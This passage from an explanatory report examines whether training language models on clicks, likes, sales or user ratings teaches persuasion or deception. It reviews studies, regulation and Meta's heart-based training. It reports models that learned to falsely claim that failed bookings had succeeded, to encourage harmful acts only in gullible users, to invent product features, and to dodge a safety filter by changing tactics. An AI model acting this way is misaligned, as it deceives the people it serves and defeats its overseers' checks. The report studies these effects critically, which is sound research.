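If the persuasive account is right, click training should also teach a model to make appeals that increase desire. These could work on regular customers who learn nothing new from the ad, and they could let the shop charge more. The loan experiment that Barro and colleagues cite fits this account better, because letters with one example loan instead of four gave people less information but raised demand. (A defender of the informative account could reply that one example is easier to take in.)

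Both accounts can be true of the same ad. To tell them apart, a company would need to know whether its new text worked on people who already knew the product, and whether it made them less sensitive to price. The AdLlama and CTOP papers report neither.

### Which wording attracts people

The best-known public evidence on headlines comes from Upworthy, a website that tested several versions of the headline and image for its stories. Researchers have released records of more than 32,000 of these tests, run between 2013 and 2015. In *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (2023), Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 versions and found that each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised its CTR by 2.3%, and that positive words lowered it. In the bookshop example, the same effect would raise a CTR of 3.1% to about 3.17%.

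A gloomy word can attract attention or suggest that something is at stake. But every version of a headline led to the same story, and the tests did not measure whether readers agreed with it or were glad they had read it. A model can therefore learn from the Upworthy data what gets people to open a story, but very little about what convinces them. It can also overuse what it learns, as the fine-tuned model did when it put "shocking" in almost half its headlines.

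Headlines often differ in content as well as wording, so Murakami, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the wording in *AdParaphrase* by collecting 725 pairs of Japanese ad texts that meant the same thing. Ten people judged which text in each pair was more attractive. They agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, but in 316 pairs at least seven of them chose the same text. The preferred texts tended to be longer and more fluent, to contain more nouns, and to use the brackets that Japanese advertisers put around words like "official site" to highlight them.

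In *AdParaphrase v2.0*, Murakami, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the study with 16,460 pairs. Of the 26 features they examined, brackets had the strongest association with preference. Judges also tended to prefer more specific wording, and to prefer texts that conveyed anticipation over those that conveyed joy. In one pair (translated here), nine judges preferred "Get up to 50% off on your first purchase" and none preferred "Up to 50% discount on your first purchase".

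These features mostly make a text easier to notice and understand. That supports the view that attractive wording works without changing anyone's mind, although judges who compare two texts side by side read far more carefully than someone scrolling past an ad.

The judges' preferences were also a poor guide to clicks. Even when all ten judges agreed, the text they preferred had the higher predicted CTR in only about 60% of pairs. The predictions came from a model built at CyberAgent, where some of the researchers work, and errors in that model may explain some of the disagreement. Meta's reward model, after all, picked the winner only 57% of the time when texts differed only in wording.

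Training on the judges' preferences changed the length and meaning of the texts as well as their style. After DPO, judges found 84% of one model's valid paraphrases attractive, compared with 23% when the researchers only prompted it. But its texts grew from about 28 characters to 42, well over the 30 that Google's ad platform allows. With another model, the share of texts that kept the original meaning fell from 91% to 63%. Rewarding attractive wording can therefore change the content of an ad unless someone checks the meaning.

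A model rewarded for clicks may learn which existing wants to appeal to. *Algorithmic Copywriting* (2019) describes a system that rewrote health-related ads to increase the chance of a click. The model had learned to use words such as "coupon" and "discount", which appeal to people's desire for small savings, and words such as "delivery", which appeal to their desire for convenience. Most people like saving money before they see any ad, so the rewritten ads seem to match a want more than create one. Still, the prospect of a discount can lead someone to buy a product they were unsure about.

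### Clicks and what people did next

Murakami and colleagues also ran a live test on Google Ads. They used GPT-4 to rewrite two advertisers' headlines, giving it examples that judges had liked and the features those judges favoured, and compared the new headlines with the existing ones.

| Advertiser | CTR | CVR | CTCVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness, two weeks | −8.5% | +41.4% | +29.4% |
| Education, two weeks | −22.3% | +149.0% | +100.0% |
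| Education, one month | −6.6% | +38.9% | +27.3% |

In all three comparisons, the new headlines drew fewer clicks per impression but more conversions per click. Rewarding clicks would have favoured the old headlines, while rewarding conversions would have favoured the new ones. A clearer headline may discourage clicks from people who wouldn't have bought anyway, without losing the advertiser any sales. But the researchers report statistical significance only for the fitness advertiser's gains in conversions per click and conversions per impression, so the falls in clicks per impression could be due to chance. Google may also have shown the two sets of headlines to different people.

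The company trials described earlier don't show a consistent pattern either. More clicks came with slightly more weekly users at Nextdoor but no detectable rise in buyers at Mercari. Neither company reports asking its users what they believed or whether they were satisfied, so we can't tell from these trials whether the text that won more clicks was also more persuasive.

### Training on likes

In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) trained a model at the software company Adobe on likes, which might seem closer to approval than clicks are. They collected about 1.6 million pairs of tweets from thousands of company accounts. In a typical pair, one account had posted two similar tweets within 45 days, and one had received many more likes. They then fine-tuned Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, to predict likes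 and to rewrite the less popular tweet as the more popular one.

The model picked the tweet with more likes in 77% of pairs from companies absent from its training data, compared with 62% for GPT-4o given ten examples. The task was easier than Meta's because the pairs had large gaps in likes and could differ in their images. The tweets were also not randomly assigned, so a tweet might have done better because it went out on the day of a product launch.

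Singh and colleagues tested their model's writing with a second language model as judge, trained on like counts from the full set of tweets, including those held back for testing. They converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The best single-pass version of their model averaged 1,299 and GPT-4o averaged 1,251, which means the judge would prefer their model's text about 57% of the time. The model and the judge learned from the same kind of data, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react.

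Singh and colleagues say that persuasive ability learned on Twitter carries over to websites, debates and arguments. Much of their evidence comes from tasks in which the model predicted reactions, such as whether an argument had changed a reader's opinion, whether a user would approve of a social media caption, or how many views a blog post would get. A model that does this well could be a useful reward model, but it might still write unconvincing text. One transfer task did require writing: models adapted a tweet for a different company's followers. GPT-4o scored 1,241 on this task, and the best of the trained models scored 1,185.

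Likes don't fully measure the "persuasiveness" in the paper's title. People who follow a company on Twitter often have a good opinion of it already, so a tweet may get many likes without changing their opinions.

### Rewarding a change of mind

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) rewarded persuasion rather than clicks. The researchers came from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they had 76,977 UK adults hold text conversations with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

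The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 of the conversations as a reward model that predicts, from the exchange so far, how much a person's belief will change. They then used best-of-N sampling rather than RL. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one that the reward model scored highest. Separately, the team fine-tuned some models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

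| Change | Added effect on agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reward model, with open models | +2.32 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | +0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Ten times more computation in pre-training | +1.59 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Information about the participant | +0.43 |
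| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with August 2024 version | +3.50 |

The reward model made replies a good deal more persuasive, while imitation added almost nothing. Similarly, at Alibaba, learning from both winners and losers worked better than imitation. Among the open models, ten times more computation added 1.83 points, so the reward model had roughly the same effect as 19 times more computation. It raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

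The persuasive replies contained many claims, and each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Prompts based on psychological techniques such as moral reframing did worse than simply asking the model to be persuasive. This blurs the line between the economists' two accounts, because the models changed people's opinions by informing them or appearing to inform them.

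Of the models' 466,769 fact-checked claims, 81% were rated accurate. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims from the open models by 2.2 percentage points. Prompting the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

False claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the largest Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. That is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a developer could remove many of the falsehoods without losing much persuasive power. A reward for belief change alone gives the developer no reason to do so. (*Moloch's Bargain*, which the next section covers, looks at the same problem when the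 reward is sales or votes.)

These results can't be applied directly to advertisements. A conversation moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model did, and a Facebook ad is even shorter. Participants were also paid to take part, while most people can scroll past an ad in a second.

### AI against expert persuaders

A second set of experiments found that language models can persuade people better than human experts do, without any training on clicks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them. The models still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers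 did.

The models' advantage seems to come from the amount they write. The average AI reply had 294 words and began almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had been coached with the AI. The same skill will probably help less in a headline, which has room for only one or two claims.

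The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for it. Compared with an unrelated conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The researchers had prompted Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but had not trained it on donations. A small bonus from a study is also easier to give away than money from one's own account.

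Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects on opinions and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. A company may therefore not be able to train on whichever effect is easier to measure and get both. The donation result shows that one model, with one prompt, could do well on behaviour, but it doesn't show that a company can safely measure opinions instead of actions, or clicks instead of opinions.

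The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about political issues, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When donors had a new chance to give after about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. A click happens within seconds of seeing an ad, so it doesn't measure whether a change of mind lasts even a day.

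### Is click training a weak form of persuasion training?

One view is that training on clicks teaches a model to persuade, though the signal is weak. A text that makes people want a product should get at least a few more clicks, and a model can learn even a weak pattern from the millions of pairs Meta has.

In belief-change experiments from 2025, a reward model trained on about 56,000 noisy conversations was enough to make open models more persuasive. This supports the idea that training on clicks could do the same, but only in part, because the reward model learned from ratings of people's opinions. Those ratings measure persuasion, which click data mostly don't. The experiments also suggest that skill at choosing facts could help text both draw clicks and change minds.

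The other view is that click training mainly teaches relevance and clear wording. The AdParaphrase features and the health ads' coupons and delivery offers fit this view better than the view that models learn to change minds. Fluency alone isn't enough, though, because the fluent titles Qwen wrote without training lost to the merchants' own. Chen and colleagues improved Qwen's titles most by showing the model a successful title to imitate, which suggests it had lacked information about what shoppers look for.

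RL amplifies strong patterns much more than weak ones. Suppose that mentioning a discount wins 60% of pairs, while a persuasive claim wins 51%. In the Bradley–Terry model, these are score advantages of about 0.41 and 0.04. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the model that best maximizes the RL objective would have about 58 times higher odds of mentioning the discount, but only about 1.5 times higher odds of making the persuasive claim. If a shop had no discount to mention, the discount effect would be smaller, and the model might use persuasive claims more.

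Current evidence favors the second view of what ad-writing models have learned, but nearly all of it concerns the features of the text and very little concerns its effect on readers. Meta could test the question directly by showing people ads from AdLlama and from the older imitation model, then asking how much they want the product and what they believe about it, both immediately and a month later. If AdLlama's ads got more clicks but the answers were the same for both models, AdLlama would have learned to attract interested people, whereas if the answers also differed, click training would have taught it to persuade.

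## Does training for sales or approval make models more deceptive?

Suppose a few of the ads suggested to the bookshop owner falsely promise "signed copies of every title". If those ads get more clicks, they become the preferred texts, because the click log doesn't record whether the shop has signed copies. Training then makes the model more likely to write the promise.

Even a small advantage has a large effect. If ads with the promise win 55% of their comparisons, then by the same calculation as in the earlier discount example, the trained model's odds of making the promise are about 7.4 times the starting model's. If the starting model made it in 1% of ads, the trained model would make it in about 7%.

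This argument holds only if buyers cannot check the claim before they act, their later complaints do not affect the reward, and the model already makes false claims sometimes, since training can only reinforce texts that a person or model has written.

### Ratings before and after the truth comes out

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop in which a chatbot can see each product's features but the customer has to ask about them. A larger language model played the customers and chose which of two conversations gave better service. The researchers trained small Llama models on about 10,000 of these choices. In one version, the simulated customer chose before learning whether the product met its needs, and in the other it chose afterwards.

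The researchers then had 200 people shop with the two chatbots in ten invented scenarios.

| Measure | Trained on ratings given before the outcome | Trained on ratings given after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were equally happy with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought. At least in this shop, real people couldn't detect the bad advice in time, and a reward that included the outcome removed most of the problem. Clicks resemble the ratings people gave before they found out, because people click before they have seen the product. Buyers can check some claims on the shop's page, such as the price, so a reward based on purchases would partly reflect whether those claims are true. But they can't check a coat's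 warmth until it arrives.

The same group measured the false claims directly in a later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters about a feature the customer wanted, before and after training it on immediate satisfaction.

| What the model knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | Claimed the product had it, after training |
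|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to answers on a multiple-choice question. Training changed those estimates much less than it changed the model's claims. It mostly weakened the link between the model's information and what it told customers, so better product data might not have helped much.

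### False claims without any training

Language models often invent product claims, and training for sales or approval could reinforce this behavior. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four models write listings for real products in a simulated marketplace. The models saw only some of each product's attributes, and the researchers checked the models' additions against the full record. Under competitive pressure, the models had fabrication rates of 63% to 80%, despite an instruction to be honest.

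The researchers tried six rewordings of the instruction, including a polite request, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only a warning that false claims would hurt the merchant's reputation helped much, and it worked only on GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fabrication was negligible when a merchant's product had no close rivals, and rose sharply when many merchants sold nearly the same thing.

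*Sell More, Play Less* (2026), a benchmark for AI sales agents, found a milder version of the same problem. Its agents occasionally offered customers discounts that were not in their scripts, despite instructions to keep to the script.

For training to favor it, a false claim also has to sell better than the honest alternative, which isn't guaranteed. In the political persuasion experiments described earlier, a model told to make things up was no more persuasive, although rewarding a model for changing people's beliefs did lower its accuracy somewhat.

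### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the whole argument on sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and told both to stay faithful to the source material.

In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for an electronics product listed on Amazon. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated customers, who read both pitches, wrote down their thoughts and chose which one to buy from. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the pitch that most customers chose. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the customers' written thoughts. El and Zou trained on 1,024 products and tested on another 1,024. GPT-4o then checked each pitch for claims that could count as deceptive under US consumer law.

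The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. It also reports a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. The table gives the rates behind these percentages and some that the abstract omits. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's text to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement.

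| Measure | Model and method | Before | After | Relative change | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% | 56.3% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% | 55.9% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% | 50.1% |
| Invented numbers in speeches | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% | 52.4% |
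| Invented numbers in speeches | Llama, text feedback | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% | 54.9% |
| Populist language in speeches | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% | 52.4% |
| Invented numbers in posts | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% | 57.5% |
| Invented numbers in posts | Llama, text feedback | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% | 52.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | Qwen, text feedback | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% | 57.5% |

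The "6.3% increase in sales" is a win rate of 56.3%. Every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products, so total sales couldn't rise. The abstract also pairs results from different models. The 6.3% figure comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation comes from Llama trained with text feedback. The election figures combine Llama's vote gain with the harms measured for Qwen. Only the social media figures all come from one model.

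The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times and averaged the results. In two of the runs, the original Llama and the trained one had the same rate, 2.54%, so the whole difference comes from the other run.

The Qwen sales result also fits the argument poorly. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by more than half, but customers hardly preferred its pitches. If false claims didn't win those customers over, something else must have made the claims more common. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing might increase false claims regardless of which pitches the researchers select. A control model trained on randomly chosen pitches would have tested this, but El and Zou didn't include one.

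A repeat of the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, produced the most convincing sales result. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% with text feedback, and it was higher in all three runs of the check. Across both audiences, misrepresentation in sales rose in all eight combinations of model, method and audience, which makes a small real effect plausible. Results for other harms were less consistent. With the second audience, invented numbers in campaign speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

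The detector adds more uncertainty. El and Zou compared its labels with human labels on 20 sales pitches, and 18 matched. Twenty examples are far too few to show that a detector can reliably measure a change of 0.3 percentage points. Some of the claims it flagged were also unsupported rather than provably false. In El and Zou's main example, a trained model described a watch case as "silicone", which may well have been true, but the product description didn't mention the material.

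These effects are much smaller than those in *Machine Bullshit*, where false claims about missing features rose by 56 percentage points. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. A chatbot may lose a sale if it honestly tells a customer that a television doesn't have 8K resolution, while a sales pitch can leave the resolution out. Most ads are closer to the pitch, so the smaller effects may better indicate how training on clicks affects ad text.

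No independent team seems to have published a replication of *Moloch's Bargain*. A useful replication would add the random control and have people check the claims against full product records.

### Can simulated customers stand in for real ones?

Simulated customers can click on ads far more often than real people do. *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared them with a real Google Ads campaign for a jelly product, which got 3,578 clicks from 974,423 impressions (0.4%). When GPT-5-nano was asked to play the audience without being reminded that most people ignore ads, it clicked 947,516 times (97%).

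The reminder helped, but the model still needed a hint that younger adults ignore ads more than older ones do. With both, its predictions for each audience segment were off by about 25 clicks a day, compared with an average of 102. A different wording of the same hint raised the error to 35. Choi and colleagues chose the best prompt using the same campaign they tested it on, so it might do worse on a different one.

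*Moloch's Bargain* avoids part of this problem because its simulated customers choose between two pitches, so a general tendency to say yes affects both equally. El and Zou also compared the simulated choices with those of 38 real people, who were shown pitches for 49 products from the original Llama and the trained version. The participants preferred the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% for the simulated customers. This is encouraging, but many of the choices concern the same few pitches, so the result is less certain than it would be with 925 independent comparisons.

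The human test doesn't show that people preferred the false claims. El and Zou don't report how many of the trained model's 49 pitches contained false claims, and at a rate of 2.6% we would expect about one. The participants may have liked the trained model's style.

For deception, it matters more whether simulated customers are too trusting than whether they share people's taste. In the marketplace study, Yang and colleagues showed language models an honest listing and a version padded with invented features. The models preferred the padded version at least 80% of the time, and often nearly always. Real shoppers have been disappointed before, and can read reviews or visit another shop. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabricated claims in ways their simulated ones don't. If so, training on simulated customers would reward falsehood more than training on real sales would.

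This objection may not apply to some future markets. El and Zou point out that if people delegate their shopping to AI agents, a language model will be the real customer.

### Learning whom to mislead

A model that knows something about its reader can learn to be honest with most people and mislead the rest. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After each round, they trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

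In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. It learned to do so within a few rounds, even though its developer had already trained it to be safe.

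Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to 2%. The background information about these users implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving the others appropriate advice. The result also held when the background information described those users differently, as long as the model could tell the two groups apart.

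The researchers chose settings in which they expected harm, and no real people took part. Their experiments show that a model can learn to target susceptible users if it can recognize them and their ratings reward manipulation, but they don't show how common such users are.

An ad-writing model can only tailor its text to a reader if it has information about that reader. AdLlama works from the advertiser's original text, so its suggestions don't depend on who will see them. Baidu's RELATE also receives the user's search query, which may reveal that someone is desperate to lose weight or worried about a child's eyesight. A system given more details about each user could tailor its text more closely.

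Two safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the data worked better overall. But in the booking task, the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to detect.

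### Does the effect spread beyond ads?

Training on one narrow task can change how a model behaves on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which El and Zou cite, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to code. This did not happen when the training requests said the flawed code was for a computer security class.

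Ad training should be less dangerous than this. Most ads are true, while every example in the harmful coding dataset betrayed the user. Readers also expect an ad to flatter its product, much as the security class expected flawed code. A KL penalty may help as well. El and Zou cite research in which it reduced this kind of spread but somewhat worsened performance on the intended task.

Nobody appears to have tested whether training a model on real ad clicks changes its behaviour elsewhere. In the closest test, *RLHS* ran general benchmarks on a Llama model trained only in the simulated shop. After training on immediate ratings, the model's average score for avoiding hallucination fell from 0.44 to 0.43, its sycophancy score worsened from 0.685 to 0.700, and it refused to reveal private information 58% of the time, down from 62%. These changes are too small to show whether the training affected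 the model's behaviour outside the shop.

General benchmarks may also miss the problem. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits learned in one of their settings often carried over to the others, yet the trained models scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. *Machine Bullshit* reports more misleading language across 100 assistant roles after training on immediate satisfaction. Many of those roles involve recommending products or services, so the result suggests that the habit spreads at least to similar tasks. But a language model scored the responses, and the people who checked its scores often disagreed with one another about what counted as misleading.

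Training can make a model less accurate even when it doesn't reward false statements. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that fine-tuning models for a warmer tone raised their chance of a wrong answer by about 8 percentage points, and by 11 points when the prompt included one of the user's beliefs. Training models to write ads also pushes them towards a particular tone, so it would be worth testing whether it makes them less accurate too.

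Any such check should compare the model before and after the ad training, because the model may already have had some of these faults. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that people often blame sycophancy on RLHF, but that one earlier study found it in models that had only been pre-trained. Another researcher failed to reproduce that finding on OpenAI's models.

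### Rewards for honesty, and complaints

Companies can make honesty part of the reward or screen the text afterwards, as Microsoft, Alibaba and Baidu did with the systems described earlier, though Baidu's extra rewards lowered the predicted conversion rate. These measures work best on claims that a company can compare with a record. A program can look up a price, but if the material of a watch case isn't listed on the advertiser's page, neither a filter nor a reward model can check whether "silicone" is true. The advertiser usually knows, so having the bookshop owner approve each text may be the best safeguard against a false promise of signed copies, provided that she reads the suggestions and doesn't mind losing the extra sales. Fully automated ads would remove this check.

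Model developers can also block some kinds of training. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign speeches, but let them train it on sales pitches.

Reputation might restrain sellers when nobody can check their claims. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty based only on customer complaints. After each round, a merchant's reputation falls by

c · (1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)

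where D is the complaint rate, r is the merchant's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. Complaints below the threshold τ, about 7.5%, cost nothing, because even honest sellers get some. The factor 1 + λr, with λ about 3.6, makes the penalty up to 4.6 times harsher for well-rated merchants. It is there because the simulation assumes that customers scrutinize a trusted seller less and so report fewer of its lies.

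Lower reputations reduced dishonest merchants' sales but not those of honest ones. The penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. Their text became more honest only when the researchers also gave them a note after each fall in reputation, suggesting that they reconsider their recent changes. When the note stayed in the prompt for later rounds, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had fabricated the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

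The models in this market followed prompts and were never trained on the results. If a company trained a model on sales over several months, lost customers would lower the reward directly, so no note would be needed. The ad systems described earlier learn from clicks or conversions on individual ads, so a customer who feels cheated and never returns has almost no effect on their training.

### What the law forbids

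In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." Under the commission's policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The commission doesn't have to prove that the advertiser meant to deceive. Advertisers also need a reasonable basis for factual claims before they publish them, so a model that guesses a product is made of silicone could cause legal trouble even if the guess is right. Vague praise such as "high-quality materials" is usually safer, because reasonable people don't take it literally. State consumer laws add other rules, and competitors can sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act.

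The European Union's main rule is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which bans false or misleading practices that are likely to lead an average consumer into a purchase they would not otherwise have made. A literally true statement can break the rule if its presentation misleads, and so can leaving out important information. Some practices are always illegal, such as falsely saying that an offer is available only for a very limited time, which a model trained on clicks could easily learn to do.

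Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, goes further but covers fewer cases. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously distort people's decisions, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that do similar harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply even if the company didn't intend the harm. A false promise about a medical treatment might be harmful enough to be covered, but an invented feature of a watch case rarely would be. The rule on vulnerable people doesn't list gullibility, so it wouldn't automatically cover the gullible users in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Under the act's preamble, ordinary advertising that complies with other laws is not manipulative in itself.

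In both places, the advertiser is generally responsible for its claims, even if software wrote them. If the bookshop owner accepts the line about signed copies, she can't defend herself by saying that Meta's model suggested it. An American advertising agency can also be liable if it helped create an ad and knew, or should have known, that the ad was deceptive.

The platform's liability is less settled. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from most liability for content that somebody else provides, and the EU's Digital Services Act has a similar exemption for companies that host users' material. It is unclear whether either law covers text written by the platform's own model. If so, the bookshop owner would bear the legal risk of a false claim, and Meta, which chooses the reward, would have less reason to train the model not to make false claims.

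## Have these methods and data reached general-purpose assistants?

AdLlama only rewrites ads. What it learned from clicks matters to people who use ChatGPT or Meta AI only if those assistants were built with the ad systems' trained weights, training method, data, people or software. The evidence is clearest for the method, because Meta and OpenAI have both trained assistants on ordinary users' reactions. It is much less clear whether any assistant has learned from ad clicks.

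### The weights

There appears to be no documented case of a company using the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of a click-trained ad writer in a general-purpose assistant. The ad systems described so far were instead built from general models. Meta built AdLlama on Llama 2 Chat, Alibaba built CTOP on Qwen-2.5-7B, and Baidu built RELATE on Qwen3-8B.

A company would gain little by building a general-purpose assistant from AdLlama, a small model descended from a 2023 chatbot. Developers usually pre-train a new model for each generation of assistants, so the old fine-tuning does not carry over.

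The ads themselves are a more plausible route. Meta trains its AI on public content from Facebook and Instagram, so a later model might be trained on ads that AdLlama wrote, unless Meta filters them out. The effect would probably be tiny. At 100 tokens each, all of the roughly 640,000 ad variations in AdLlama's trial would total 64 million tokens. That is 0.006% of a trillion, and according to a Meta transparency page, the usual training set contains trillions. The real share could be larger, because Meta has run far more ads than the trial included. But the pre-training data wouldn't include which ads had performed best.

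### Meta's hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts to train an assistant at Meta, much as Jiang and colleagues had used clicks to train an ad writer. They trace their approach to recommendation systems that learn from clicks, views and likes, including one from Facebook. Neither paper cites the other, so the two teams may have developed similar methods independently by combining RLHF with Meta's long experience of learning from clicks.

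About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers collected a million replies, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation, and raised the share with hearts to 10%. They then trained a reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. Because the model learned from single replies instead of pairs, it could do well by recognizing the kind of conversation in which people give hearts, without using the wording of the reply. A model trained on raw CTR has the same weakness.

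The assistant was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. For each prompt it wrote four replies, and training made the best-scoring one more likely, with a KL penalty. Two other reward models, trained on the judgements of paid annotators, scored helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts. The researchers fixed the weights on those two rewards at 0.7 and 0.3 and gave the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then tested the three resulting assistants on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

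| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | baseline | +9.7% (p = 0.034) | +28% (p < 0.001) |
| Change in helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger gain is convincing, but the smaller one is less certain than its p-value indicates. The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but one person may have sent many of them.

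The replies changed mostly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The heart-trained assistants' use of "bye" is a clear example of overoptimization. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to get one. Both assistants learned to end conversations, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish.

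In Han and colleagues' results, the version that gained 28% more hearts lost 16% of its helpfulness score and also did worse on safety, although they write in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The version with the lower weight is better evidence for the method. The heart reward model also tended to score proper refusals too low, and it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. A developer who uses hearts therefore needs another part of the reward to train for accuracy.

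A live test doesn't establish that Meta made either version its standard assistant. But the heart model could influence the assistant without being used to train it. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the heart model's average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated closely (0.95) with the hearts each version got in live tests. The researchers recommend using the score, along with other checks, to decide which models to release. The ten versions had not been trained to raise that score, so the correlation might be weaker for versions that had.

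### OpenAI's thumbs

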